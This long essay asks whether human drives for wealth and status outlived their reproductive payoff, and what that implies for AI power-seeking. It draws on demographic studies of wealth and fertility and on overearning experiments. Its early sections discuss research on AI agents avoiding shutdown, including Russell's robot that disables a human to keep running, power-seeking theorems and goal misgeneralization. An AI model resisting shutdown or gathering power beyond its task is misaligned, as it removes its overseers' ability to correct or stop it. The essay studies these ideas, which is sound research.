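# Human Drives for Wealth and Status After Their Reproductive Payoff, and What They Imply for Power-Seeking in AI

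## The dispute over where the wish for power comes from

People in rich countries keep working for wealth and status well past the point where either has much effect on how many children they have. This is a puzzle for evolutionary biology because natural selection shapes what animals want only through fitness, which is an organism's genetic contribution to later generations. Researchers usually measure fitness in people by counting their children or later descendants. A desire for wealth and status could have spread among our ancestors if those who had it left more descendants. But after industrial societies went through the demographic transition, from high birth and death rates to low ones, wealth and status no longer reliably brought more children.

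People have since used this puzzle to argue about whether AI will seek power. On the relic reading, natural selection produced human power drives, and AI systems need not share them. The training reading is nearly the opposite, that human power drives show how any optimizing process, including AI training, can turn a useful means into an end. On the continuing-use reading, which is simpler, people seek wealth and power because these still help them get what they now want, whatever the effect on fitness.

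The dispute depends on a distinction from decision theory between instrumental and terminal goals. An agent wants an instrumental goal only because it helps to get something else. It wants a terminal goal for its own sake, so it keeps pursuing that goal even when doing so leads to nothing further. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, lists fun and delicious food as terminal goals and plastic as an instrumental one, since people make plastic for its uses.

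Wealth is hard to sort in this way because it can be a means to two different things. It may serve something its owner wants, such as a house or a safe old age. It may also have served fitness, which need not be anybody's goal. A herder who wanted cattle, and had eight children because of his cattle, may never have wanted eight children. Wealth was a proxy for fitness, meaning something that was correlated with the rewarded outcome during selection or training but can stop being correlated with it later.

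### The relic reading

Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the best-known case for this view in "Don't Fear the Terminator," published in *Scientific American* in 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and argue that this ability does not determine what the goal is. They compare it to horns, which are also a powerful adaptation and do not produce a drive to dominate either.

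LeCun and Zador next argue that natural selection built instincts to survive and reproduce into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. Among humans' often violent primate ancestors, intelligence was key to social dominance and helped individuals reproduce. They think this history explains why people so readily conflate intelligence with the drive to dominate. Their last premise is that AI systems did not evolve by natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. They conclude that machine intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, and that even a sentient AI would not want to take over the world.

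LeCun and Zador cite other intelligent animals as support. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males frequently fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live largely alone. The females do not seek dominance, and competing males occasionally fight over access to them. The elephants are the better evidence. Males and females have much the same brain, yet the drive is strong in the sex that reproduces more by being dominant, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence brings the drive with it. But the comparison shows only that selection can produce a drive for dominance where dominance helps an animal reproduce. To conclude that machines will lack the drive, LeCun and Zador must also assume that only natural selection could produce it, and they offer no separate argument for that.

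The psychologist Steven Pinker had reached the same conclusion earlier. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argued that despots are a product of natural selection acting on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. His 2018 article in Popular Science, *We're told to fear robots*, extends the point from dominance to wealth. He writes that reasoning in the human brain comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, and that the bundling varies from person to person. A system that engineers design, he argues, could just as easily resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, ingenious creatures who barbecue themselves for people to eat.

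In a social media post reported by The Decoder, LeCun later emphasized that the drive to dominate differs from person to person and has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence." In another post, covered by Futurism, he wrote that evolution gave humans drives for dominance or for submission. His argument has some force, because if many highly capable people, as LeCun says of himself, have no wish to be anyone's boss, then high capability does not require that wish. The argument is less reassuring about outcomes. When LeCun made it to the journalist Billy Perrigo, Perrigo replied that people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. In *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, Perrigo also quotes LeCun as saying that orangutans lack the drive because it is "completely useless to them."

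### The training reading

That last remark is a significant concession, because it makes usefulness the reason selection put the drive into some species and not others. The training reading starts from the same observation and can be put in the same form as LeCun and Zador's own argument. Intelligence supplies means and leaves goals open. People got their goals from natural selection, an optimizing process that keeps whatever scores well by some measure and drops the rest. Wealth and rank went together with fitness for long enough that selection made people want them for their own sake. AI training is also an optimizing process, with reward as its measure. Where money, computing power or control over others regularly helps a system earn reward, training can turn these into terminal goals.

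LeCun told Perrigo that building a goal of domination into an AI system would be stupid and that nobody would buy the product. That is a good answer to the worry that someone will deliberately build the goal in, but it doesn't address the worry that the goal will arise without anyone intending it, as it presumably did in people.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) formalizes one step of this reasoning. It defines a training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's learned behavior is the best possible in the situations it met during training. Usually the set has more than one member. In the video game CoinRun, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted its training equally well. When experimenters moved the coin, the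 agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. The end of the level had been a proxy for the coin, much as wealth may have been a proxy for children. But money is useful for many things, while the end of the level was only where the coin happened to be, so the example doesn't show whether training would lead an agent to pursue something as broadly useful as money or power.

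The relic and training readings therefore share their account of human beings: selection built the drive in because it was useful. One of their disagreements is about whether it took natural selection to do so. Pinker's reason for thinking selection special, which he gave in a 2020 conversation with the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the Future of Life Institute, is that it is a competition, driven by relative success at capturing scarce resources and mates. A defender of the training reading can answer that competition mattered only because it made resources pay, and that any training in which resources pay will do as well. (Some people doubt that AI escapes natural selection in the first place. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on the subject, opens with a warning from OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever that selection will favor badly programmed systems that put their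 own survival first.)

The other disagreement is about what AI training rewards. Training that rewards helpful and obedient answers gives a system no obvious reason to value power, and on the training reading it should produce something closer to the submissive drives that LeCun has in mind. Training on long tasks could give a system such a reason if an agent does better by first gathering money or access. So on this reading, whether an AI comes to value power depends on what its training rewards, which researchers can check.

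### The continuing-use reading

On the continuing-use reading, the wish for wealth and power is still useful, whereas the previous two accounts assume it has outlived its use. Money still buys housing, medical care and the freedom to leave a bad employer, and rank still brings deference and influence over decisions. This explanation requires neither reproductive fitness nor a special drive for wealth or power. A commenter in *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, an online discussion of LeCun's views, similarly suggested that much dominant behavior in animals is a means to the best mates or the largest share of food.

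The counterpart for machines is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different terminal goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Russell's standard example is a robot that fetches coffee. Even without a fear of death, the robot has reason to get out of the way of a truck, because it can't deliver the coffee if it is destroyed.

In the online debate that followed the 2019 article, Russell gave LeCun and Zador a more pointed version of his argument. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee, a nearby human has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The best plan then includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot hatred or a survival instinct. LeCun answered that the robot's interest in staying on would vanish once it had delivered the coffee, and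 that designers would have to be unbelievably stupid to leave out safeguards. He also argued that instrumental subgoals drive behavior much more weakly than hardwired objectives do, and cited orangutans' lack of dominance as evidence. Zador objected that attacking humans invites retaliation and so is rarely the best plan outside Russell's toy world. Russell held that designers always leave something out of the objective. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years before, Russell took this as proof that a powerful system had been running on the wrong objective.

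Pinker gave his own counterexamples in the 2020 conversation. An iPhone does nothing to stop its owner from dropping it into a toilet, and a honeybee dies when it stings, for the good of the colony. These examples refute the idea that every complex system must protect itself at all costs. They don't refute instrumental convergence, because the bee's death serves what Pinker describes as the bee's goal, and an iPhone makes no plans that its destruction could upset. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies likewise accepts that if dying somehow got the coffee delivered, a robot without a survival instinct might do so more readily than a person would. Russell told Pinker that he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who feared a will to dominance. He said the trouble comes from a system's efforts to gather whatever resources help it meet the objectives people specify.

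Several mathematical results try to say how general this is. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work with Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for already being there, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E averages over possible reward functions. If rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, and a state where the agent may either stay or move for good to one other state has power 2/3, the expected larger of two draws. Their theorems concern environments with a certain symmetry, in which one action leads to a copy of everything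 the alternative offers and perhaps more. They take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and prove that the action with more options is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the alternative is. Staying switched on usually has that advantage over shutdown. The proofs assume perfectly optimal agents, and they count all shufflings equally, whereas designers pick rewards on purpose, a limit that Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

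Krakovna and Kramar consider only the goals that fit an agent's training, and ask what the agent does in a new situation where one action shuts it down. A shutdown state can give its reward only once, while a state the agent can keep returning to gives its reward repeatedly. Swapping the two rewards therefore turns a goal that favors shutdown into one that opposes it, without changing anything the agent experienced in training. With n such returning states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or about 91 percent with ten states. They assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that training picks it at random from the compatible set, that rewards are never negative, that the agent gives great weight to the future, and that the new situation never leads back to familiar states. The theorem is about trained agents, but it does not prove the training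 reading, because the agent avoids shutdown only because staying on is useful for most of the goals it might have, not because it wants survival or power for its own sake.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models an agent that maximizes expected utility in a finite decision tree, rather than rewards over time. The agent's goals are drawn at random, without favoring any outcome, and its power is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. The agent is more likely to choose an option that offers everything another does and more, and almost surely will if that option widens the range in every direction. But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney also proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of options. He finds an element of truth in the claim that artificial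 agents pursue power by default, but thinks it has limited predictive value except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

### When the payoff disappears

That people keep seeking wealth after its reproductive benefit has fallen does not by itself show which of the three readings is right, because all three allow for it. Cases where more wealth or power no longer does anything for the person or system pursuing it are more informative, such as when someone keeps adding to a fortune too large to spend in a lifetime.

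If the relic reading is right, people should keep seeking wealth and status after the reproductive payoff has ended, some much more than others, and only many generations of selection could remove the drive. An AI system should show no comparable attachment unless someone builds it in. The training reading predicts the same persistence in people, but also in machines. An agent that was rewarded for gathering a resource should, at least sometimes, keep gathering it after it has become worthless. If training never rewarded the resource, no attachment should form.

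Under the continuing-use reading, people and machines should stop pursuing money or control once they notice that it no longer gets them anything, as LeCun expected of the robot that had delivered its coffee. If they continue, the cause may still be habit, which is behavior that a situation triggers even when its outcome is no longer wanted. An observer therefore has to allow time for learning before concluding that anyone wants money or control for its own sake. Unlike the other two readings, this one also predicts that a capable agent whose training never rewarded money or control should seek them as soon as it meets a task in which they help.

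## Population records on whether wealth still brings children

All three readings assume that wealth and status once brought people more children and no longer reliably do. Researchers can check this by comparing how many children richer and poorer people have within the same population. The results depend a good deal on whether they look at men or women, and on whether they include childless people.

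### The inverse relation

There is good evidence that wealth used to bring more children, at least for men. Among the Yomut Turkmen, herders in Iran, wealthier men had more children for their age. Researchers found that rich men, skilled hunters and warriors in other small societies also had more children. According to von Rueden (2016), the advantage was greatest under the rulers of early states and empires, who could keep many women for themselves. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reviews many positive associations between wealth and fertility in small-scale and subsistence populations, but also numerous studies that found a negative association or none, especially among people who had come to depend on markets.

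During the demographic transition, fertility fell from more than four children per woman to around two. Liu and Lummaa (2013) note that in Africa the decline had begun only about three decades before they wrote. Evolutionary biologists took up the subject after Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, drew attention to differences in fertility between people in the same society. He reviewed evidence on "endowment", his term for wealth, success and measured aptitudes, and concluded that in modern urban societies the better endowed had fewer children.

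Vining called the inverse relation between wealth and fertility the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the field that explains social behavior by natural selection. The field's basic postulate, as he put it, was that individuals exploit favorable environments to increase their genetic representation in the next generation. Rich people live in about as favorable an environment as humans ever have, yet they seemed to be doing the opposite. Vining did find a positive relation among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising. He pointed out that sociobiologists most often cited these people to support the postulate, although the relation was inverse for earlier and later generations.

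Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, found no correlation between social status and number of children in a representative sample of French-Canadian men, even with a more reliable count of children than earlier researchers had used. Status did correlate strongly with what Pérusse called potential fertility, which he estimated from how often a man had sex, and accounted for as much as 62 percent of the variation in that estimate. He concluded that high-status men would still have had substantially more children without contraception and monogamy.

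If Pérusse is right, status still brought men sex, but sex no longer brought children, and the men's motives did not have to change. His 62 percent figure concerns births that mostly did not happen, so it is weak evidence about present fitness. It does suggest that the link between status and reproduction, which selection had rewarded, broke at the step from sex to children.

### Counting the childless

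Vining and Pérusse wrote before researchers could easily use large surveys that follow people throughout their working lives. Later researchers analyzed men and women separately and made sure to include childless men. They also tried to separate income from education. Education raises income but can delay parenthood or otherwise lower fertility, so a single "status" score may hide two opposite effects.

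An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose that wealth helps men become fathers but doesn't affect how many children they have after that. Among 100 poor men, 35 never have children, compared with 15 among 100 rich men, and every father has two. The poor men have 65 × 2 = 130 children, an average of 1.3 each, and the rich men have 85 × 2 = 170, an average of 1.7. A researcher who counts all 200 men will find that the rich have about 31 percent more children than the poor, but one who recruits only fathers, perhaps through a school, will find no difference.

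*Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans* (Nettle and Pollet, 2008) found that British men with higher incomes had more children because fewer of them were childless. Women with higher personal incomes had fewer children. The paper used the National Child Development Study, which follows people born in a single week of March 1958. Collins notes in a blog post on the paper, *Male income and reproductive success*, that the men were 46 at the last count, an age by which men have had about 96 percent of their children.

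Nettle and Pollet also compared selection gradients, which measure how steeply reproductive success rises with a trait, in Britain and seven other societies. The gradients for male wealth were weakest in industrial countries and strongest in subsistence societies with extensive polygyny, in which some men have several wives. But even the weakest were at least as strong as those reported in field studies of other species. Men's reproductive advantage from wealth had therefore shrunk but not disappeared. Such a gradient changes later generations only if genes contribute to the trait, and counts of children cannot establish whether they do.

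The most detailed American analysis is *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* (Stulp, Sear and colleagues, 2016). It used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 (NLSY79), which began with 12,686 people born between 1957 and 1964 and had followed them to ages 47 to 56 by 2012. Rosemary Hopcroft had earlier used the same survey to relate people's income in 2010 to the number of children they had, and found a positive association for men and a negative one for women. Stulp and colleagues objected that income in 2010 could not have influenced a decision to have a child in 1985, so they measured income throughout adult life. They also treated income separately from net worth, which is what people own minus what they owe.

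The study sorted people of the same age and sex into five income groups and compared their numbers of surviving children, adjusting for education, religion, region and several other factors. Among white and Hispanic men, higher income went with more children. Among black men, higher lifetime income went with fewer children, but higher net worth went with more. The associations were strongest for income and net worth between the ages of 25 and 35, when most people have their children. Removing the adjustments made little difference, so for these men at least, the positive result does not depend on how the analysis handled education.

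Other studies also find that wealthier men have more children. Barthold, Myrskylä and Jones (2012), cited by Stulp and colleagues, attribute the difference between the sexes in modern Europe to childlessness, as Nettle and Pollet did for Britain. One possible reason is that poor men are less likely to find a partner. Stulp and colleagues suggest testing how much partner choice explains the positive effect of wealth in men, and relationship status seemed to matter in their data.

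*Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* examines how fertility varies with aptitude, which is part of Vining's definition of endowment. It uses military records from 18 cohorts of conscripts and includes a comparison between brothers, which removes much of the influence of family background. Men in the lowest category of cognitive ability had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, while men in the highest category had only 0.14 more. This is indirect evidence about wealth, because test scores are not income. It contradicts the claim that men with greater aptitudes have fewer children and, like the British finding, shows most of the difference at the bottom of the scale.

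### Women's earnings

Among women in the NLSY79, those with higher lifetime incomes had fewer children in every ethnic group. This is consistent with Vining's inverse relation, but it may also arise because having a child lowers a woman's earnings, especially in the United States, where paid maternity leave is rare. A comparison made at the end of her working life cannot separate that effect from the effect of income on how many children she has.

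Stulp and colleagues tried to separate them by following people from one birth to the next. White women who had earned more in the previous year were less likely to have a child, but their earnings two and three years earlier usually made no difference. Women cutting their hours during pregnancy and then taking unpaid leave would produce this pattern. White women with higher net worth were more likely to have a first child and a second. Black and Hispanic women who had earned more two years earlier were more likely to become mothers. In Sweden, where leave is generous and the state bases a mother's leave pay largely on her previous earnings, women with higher incomes are more likely to become mothers.

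The negative association for women therefore arises partly because having children reduces their resources and partly because of national policy. For the first two births, it is weak evidence that women with more resources choose not to use them for children. But for both sexes and in nearly every ethnic group, people with more net worth were less likely to have a third child, although the effects were small among white men.

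The survey does not consistently record partners' income, so Stulp and colleagues had to leave it out, even though couples presumably decide on children together. Women in the survey also reported 7 percent more surviving children than men did, which makes the results for men less certain. The gap is probably due in part to men underreporting children from earlier or extramarital relationships.

### Why fertility fell

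None of this explains why people had fewer children than their ancestors when they could afford more. Contraception is the simplest explanation. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, a review of the evolutionary hypotheses, describes this explanation as adaptive lag, in which natural selection never shaped human psychology to arrive at the best family size because sex reliably led to births. Once contraception let people have sex without having children, fertility could fall even though people still wanted sex and status. This fits Pérusse's findings well.

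However, the hypothesis doesn't easily explain why people have the children they do. Stulp and colleagues compared the American families with a random process in which everyone has the same rate of reproduction. Childless people and people with one child were much rarer than that process predicts, and about twice as many white families had two children as it predicts. Contraception makes it possible to stop at two but doesn't explain why people choose to. People who control births this closely and still nearly always have a child seem to want children for their own sake.

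A second group of explanations concerns what parents spend on each child. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, in *An Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, argue that new technology raised the return on schooling and training for both sexes and raised women's wages relative to work at home, so time spent on children meant giving up more income. Together with more efficient birth control, this led people to start having children later and stop at two. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* adds that children in modern economies no longer offset part of their costs by helping to produce food. As other dangers to children recede, how well they do depends more on what their parents invest in them.

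This helps to explain why the rich do not have far larger families. Spending on tuition, private schools and help with a first house has no obvious upper limit. If parents could usefully spend only a fixed amount on each child, a family with twice the money could raise twice as many. Lawson and Mace (2010), in *Optimizing Modern Family Size*, asked British mothers about economic hardship. Mothers with low incomes and little education perceived the greatest cost in going from one child to two, but relatively wealthy and well-educated mothers perceived the greater cost for every further child.

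Shenk, Kaplan and Hooper (2016), in *Status Competition, Inequality, and Fertility*, give competition for rank a larger role. In their model, parents decide how much to invest in each child's embodied capital (health, strength and skills) and how much in the child's social status. Whatever they invest in one child is unavailable to another. The model varies the level of inequality and the intensity of competition for status. Greater inequality means parents gain more by raising a child's rank. Because status is defined as relative rank, competition can escalate: a family that invests more to move its child up moves other children down, which gives their parents reason to invest more too. Under conditions like those in societies going through the transition, investment in both skills and status rises and fertility falls substantially, with the largest drop where inequality is high and competition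 intense.

Hooper drew the idea partly from the Tsimane, whom he had studied. He told Progress Educational Trust, in *West's fertility fall-off down to obsession with social status, says study*, that when Tsimane families moved closer to Spanish-speaking market towns, they began to buy expensive wristwatches, or a nylon backpack for a child who would once have carried a traditional woven bag to school. He saw these purchases largely as status symbols, and noticed that families also became smaller. In Emory University's *Conspicuous consumption may drive fertility down* (2016), he calls lower child mortality, birth control and later childbearing very important but not enough to explain how far family size has dropped. A longer version of that article on Phys.org quotes him as saying that evolved psychology "may be misfiring" and causing people to overinvest in social standing. The model shows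 that competition for status could reduce family size, but does not establish that it caused the decline anywhere.

Other researchers emphasize the spread of norms. The large number of two-child families in the American data suggests a two-child norm, because a purely economic calculation would be unlikely to lead families with very different means to the same number. Norms can also lead people to have few children even when they gain little from it materially. A couple may stop at two because their neighbors do, long after the original reason no longer applies to them.

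*Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, a study of Chilean women, groups these explanations into models of mortality risk, economic investment and cultural transmission, and treats the three as complementary. The explanations differ in what they imply about wealth. If parents need money to give each child a start in life, wealth is still useful to them even when it does not lead to more children. If they are competing for rank, much of what each family spends only offsets what the others spend.

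### Mongolia and rural Poland

Countries in the middle of the transition show some of these changes as they happen. Alvergne and Lummaa (2014), in *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia*, studied women in a formerly socialist country that had privatized on a large scale. Among women past childbearing age, those in cities had the fewest descendants, but within every region wealthier women had more than poorer ones. If cities are also richer, pooling the regions can make wealth appear to go with fewer children, even though it goes with more in each one. Similarly, in the American data, white respondents had the highest incomes and the fewest children of the three ethnic groups, but among white men, the better paid had more children.

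After Mongolia liberalized its economy, education lowered women's fertility in every region but made them wealthier only in the cities. As the market economy spread, the returns to education grew, and women who limited their families in order to study became wealthier. Alvergne and Lummaa conclude that selection favored mechanisms that respond to opportunities for raising status rather than mechanisms for having as many children as possible. Their results support this best for the cities. In the countryside, educated women also had fewer children but did not get richer, so some other influence must have lowered their fertility.

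Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2015), in *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality*, interviewed women in 21 villages and one town in rural Poland, where families were leaving subsistence farming for paid work. Their analysis covers 1,972 women. They define wealth as resources and status as access to resources, and they measured two kinds of each. The wealth measures are farming wealth, such as land, cows and tractors, and non-farming wealth, such as computers, cars and rooms. The status measures are educational capital, which combines a woman's schooling with her parents' schooling and work, and market integration, which reflects the household's jobs. The table shows the change in number of births associated with an increase of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in each measure.

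| Measure | Average change in births | Range across communities |
|---|---|---|
| Educational capital | −7% | −20% to +13% |
| Market integration | −5% | −8% to −2% |
| Non-farming wealth | +3% | −5% to +11% |
| Farming wealth | +5% | +1% to +8% |

Resources were associated with more children, but the means of getting resources in a modern economy were associated with fewer. The average effect of non-farming wealth is uncertain once the effect is allowed to differ between communities. That average also combines opposite patterns. Among women with little educational capital, wealthier women had more children, as is typical of societies before the transition. Among women with a great deal of it, wealthier women had fewer, as is typical of societies after the transition. Both patterns existed side by side, most clearly in communities where people could still live by farming.

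Two of Colleran and colleagues' results don't fit easily with the explanations above. The most educated women were no wealthier than others, and they did not start having children significantly later, but they stopped earlier. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that women have fewer children in order to become richer, and Colleran and colleagues put more weight on changing preferences. In earlier work, they had found that less educated women came to prefer small families once enough educated women lived in their community.

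The other result is that fertility was lower in the more equal communities. The correlation between inequality in non-farming wealth and the average number of children was 0.65. Shenk and colleagues' model predicts the opposite, with the lowest fertility where inequality is high. The data, which cover 22 communities at a single point in time, don't support the model, but they may not refute it either, because the more equal communities in this part of Poland were also the furthest along in the move to a market economy.

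### Whether small families pay off later

Small families could still increase fitness. Parents who have two children instead of four may give them such a good start in life that the family has more great-grandchildren. Stulp and colleagues recall in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* that many early attempts to explain low fertility were theoretical accounts of whether it could increase fitness in the long run. Testing the idea requires records of several generations, which few countries have.

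*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) uses records of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. The records include the occupation of the head of the household and the number of children in the family each person came from, as well as all of that person's registered descendants to the end of 2009.

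Some of those descendants were still young and might have more children, so Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more each living descendant would have, given their age, sex and number of children so far. They then multiplied this estimate by the share of genes the descendant had in common with the original cohort member, which is 0.5 for a child, 0.25 for a grandchild, and halves with each further generation. For example, a hypothetical grandchild expected to have 1.2 more children adds 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3. The sum over all descendants is the cohort member's estimated fitness.

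Small families did have other benefits. People from families of one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher than people from families of seven or more, and many more of them went to university. The benefits were greatest where the parents already had a high social position. Most of them lasted, though weaker, to the parents' great-grandchildren.

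They did not translate into fitness. People with more children had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren, in a nearly straight line that did not flatten even at the largest family sizes. If small families left more descendants in the long run, the line would have peaked at a moderate number of children. The number of children correlated at 0.84 with estimated fitness, and the number that maximized fitness was far above the actual average of 1.7. People who grew up in the largest families had slightly higher estimated fitness than people from the smallest, despite their poorer schooling.

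This is strong evidence against the long-run defense of small families, though it comes from one cohort in one part of Sweden. In the same cohort, people whose parents were unskilled manual workers had 0.16 standard deviations fewer children than people from the highest occupational group. This difference was small, but it was larger among men because so many men from poorer families were childless. In the next generation, the family's original position no longer affected the number of children.

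The first of these results may partly reflect the exceptional period that Vining identified, when people born between 1915 and 1929 had many of their children. The men in the British and American surveys were born between 1957 and 1964, too late to have had children in that period, but the better-paid men still had more children, except among black Americans.

Researchers outside evolutionary biology have begun to base assumptions on the Swedish result. *Two universal pathways in demographic transition*, published in June 2026, assumes that households maximize their children's total economic output rather than the number of children, and cites Goodman and colleagues in support. In that model, parents who cared only about the number of offspring would give their children no education.

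### How much of the payoff remains

In rich countries, wealth increases the number of children men have by less than it used to, and most of the remaining effect comes from avoiding poverty. A man who moves from a low income to an average one is more likely to become a father. There is much less evidence that a man who is already well off has more children if he gets richer, and higher net worth seems, if anything, to make a third child less likely. Women who earn more tend to have fewer children, but this is partly because having children reduces earnings, and the relation can reverse where the state protects mothers' incomes.

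The surveys are least informative about the very rich, who are the most vivid examples of the puzzle. To protect respondents' privacy, the NLSY79 does not report the highest incomes exactly, and in some years it gives everyone in the top 2 percent the same average figure. This did little harm to Stulp and colleagues' analysis, which did not focus on the very rich, but nobody can use these data to find out whether a second hundred million dollars brings any more children than the first.

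So wealth still serves fitness in some ways, and a man who works for a raise because he wants to marry and start a family is poor evidence of a drive that has outlived its use. It is harder to explain why people with ample means stop at about two children when, in Sweden at least, every further child would have added to their fitness. They spend the money on the children they already have, or on their own position. Giving a child a good start fits the continuing-use reading, but it would not explain why someone keeps earning after the children are provided for. Birth records can't answer that question because they don't show what people want the money for.

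## Studies of people who earn more than they can use

People who keep earning when they have no further use for the money may want it for itself, or they may be used to working. Philosophers and psychologists described such people long before anyone tried to reproduce their behavior in a laboratory.

### Money as an end in itself

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill argued that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he had to explain why people seem to want so many other things. He wrote that money is at first no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that its worth lies entirely in what it will buy. Yet "the desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to use it," and this desire to possess keeps growing while the desires that money could satisfy fade.

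Mill explained this by association. Someone who has satisfied many desires with money comes to connect money with satisfaction, until having it pleases him and failing to get it makes him unhappy. He thought the same was true of power and fame, except that these also seem to give some immediate pleasure of their own. Their strongest attraction, though, is the immense help they give people in getting whatever else they want. So in Mill's account, people come to want power as a terminal goal because it is first useful for other things.

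The philosopher G. E. Moore complained in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, that desiring money for its own sake contradicts Mill's claim that people desire only pleasure. Mill's defense was that money desired in this way has become part of happiness. Their disagreement was about ethics, but it also raises a difficulty for psychology. If a miser counts his coins because counting calms him, the coins are still a means to being calm. We would have reason to think he wanted the coins themselves only if he kept hoarding after it stopped calming him.

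Even then, the rich man might be acting from habit, which Mill treated separately. Mill wrote that a person with a settled purpose may carry on after the pleasure has gone, and may come to desire a thing only because he is used to pursuing it. Mill thus distinguished the main possible causes of a rich man's hard work, though his only evidence was what people can observe in themselves and others.

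The American psychologist Gordon Allport turned Mill's remark into a general theory of motivation. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. A miser may have learned thrift when he was desperately poor, and become more miserly after the need has passed. A businessman who has long been financially secure works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on his plans. He seems to want to carry out his plans more than he wants money, since he can end up with less of it.

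Allport was arguing against psychologists, such as William McDougall, who traced all adult motives to a few inborn instincts. His theory fits poorly with the relic reading because his miser learned to hoard within his own lifetime. A defender of that reading can reply that natural selection made people quick to learn such things. The theory fits the training reading better, since it describes a means becoming an end through learning and doesn't require natural selection. But it supports that reading only if Allport's evidence shows new goals, and much of it could equally show habits.

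Allport's evidence includes behavior that outlived its original reason, but it doesn't show that the rats or the workers he described wanted anything new. Rats that had learned a task only because they were hungry often went on performing it when they were full. Other rats kept to a long, difficult path for some time after they had learned a shorter one. In a third experiment, a researcher irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky liquid that they tried to scratch off. A month later, the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often, though a microscope showed no trace of irritation. Allport also cited industrial research in which workers sped up for special incentives and kept up the pace after the incentives ended.

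McDougall had already raised an objection to theories of this kind. If practice turned activities into motives, walking and dressing should be among people's strongest motives, but people do them almost entirely for other reasons. Allport replied that only unfinished skills and tasks act as motives. A child learning to speak will talk for the sake of talking, while a fluent adult talks to get something done. Art and science are never finished, so an interest in them can last a lifetime. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens his evidence from rats, whose habits were already well learned. It would also explain why money so easily becomes an end in itself, since there is no size at which a fortune is complete.

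### The chocolate experiments

In ordinary life it is hard to tell when people have earned too much, because they may be saving for retirement, emergencies or their heirs. Christopher Hsee, a behavioral scientist at the University of Chicago, and three colleagues designed a task that removes these reasons for earning more, and published the results in *Overearning* (2013). According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), each participant sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music. Pressing a button interrupted the music with a short, unpleasant noise like wood being sawed. Listening to the noise stood in for work. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 noises, and low earners got one for every 120. In a second phase they could eat the chocolates, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take leftovers with them.

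The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average, ate 4.3 and wasted the rest. The low earners earned 2.5. The high earners had said beforehand that they could eat just under four, so they had not overestimated their appetites. A separate group who only read a description of the procedure chose four as the most satisfying number, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*.

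Hsee and his colleagues concluded that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough, which they call mindless accumulation. The averages give a rough check on this. If people stopped once they had enough, and four chocolates were enough, they would listen to 80 noises at the high rate and 480 at the low rate. If they stopped when they were tired, they would listen to the same number at either rate. The high earners listened to about 214 and the low earners to about 300, which is much closer to the second pattern. It isn't strange that the low earners settled for fewer chocolates, since each one took six times as much work. The high earners, however, listened to about 128 of their 214 noises to earn chocolates that they left uneaten.

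In another experiment, participants earned jokes, which a computer then showed them in a fixed period of three minutes, so anyone who earned too many had too little time to enjoy each one. The best number was 6.6 on average, but participants earned 11.3, which left them about 16 seconds per joke. Other participants, whom the researchers first asked to think about how many jokes they wanted, earned 6.9, close to the best number, and reported being significantly happier.

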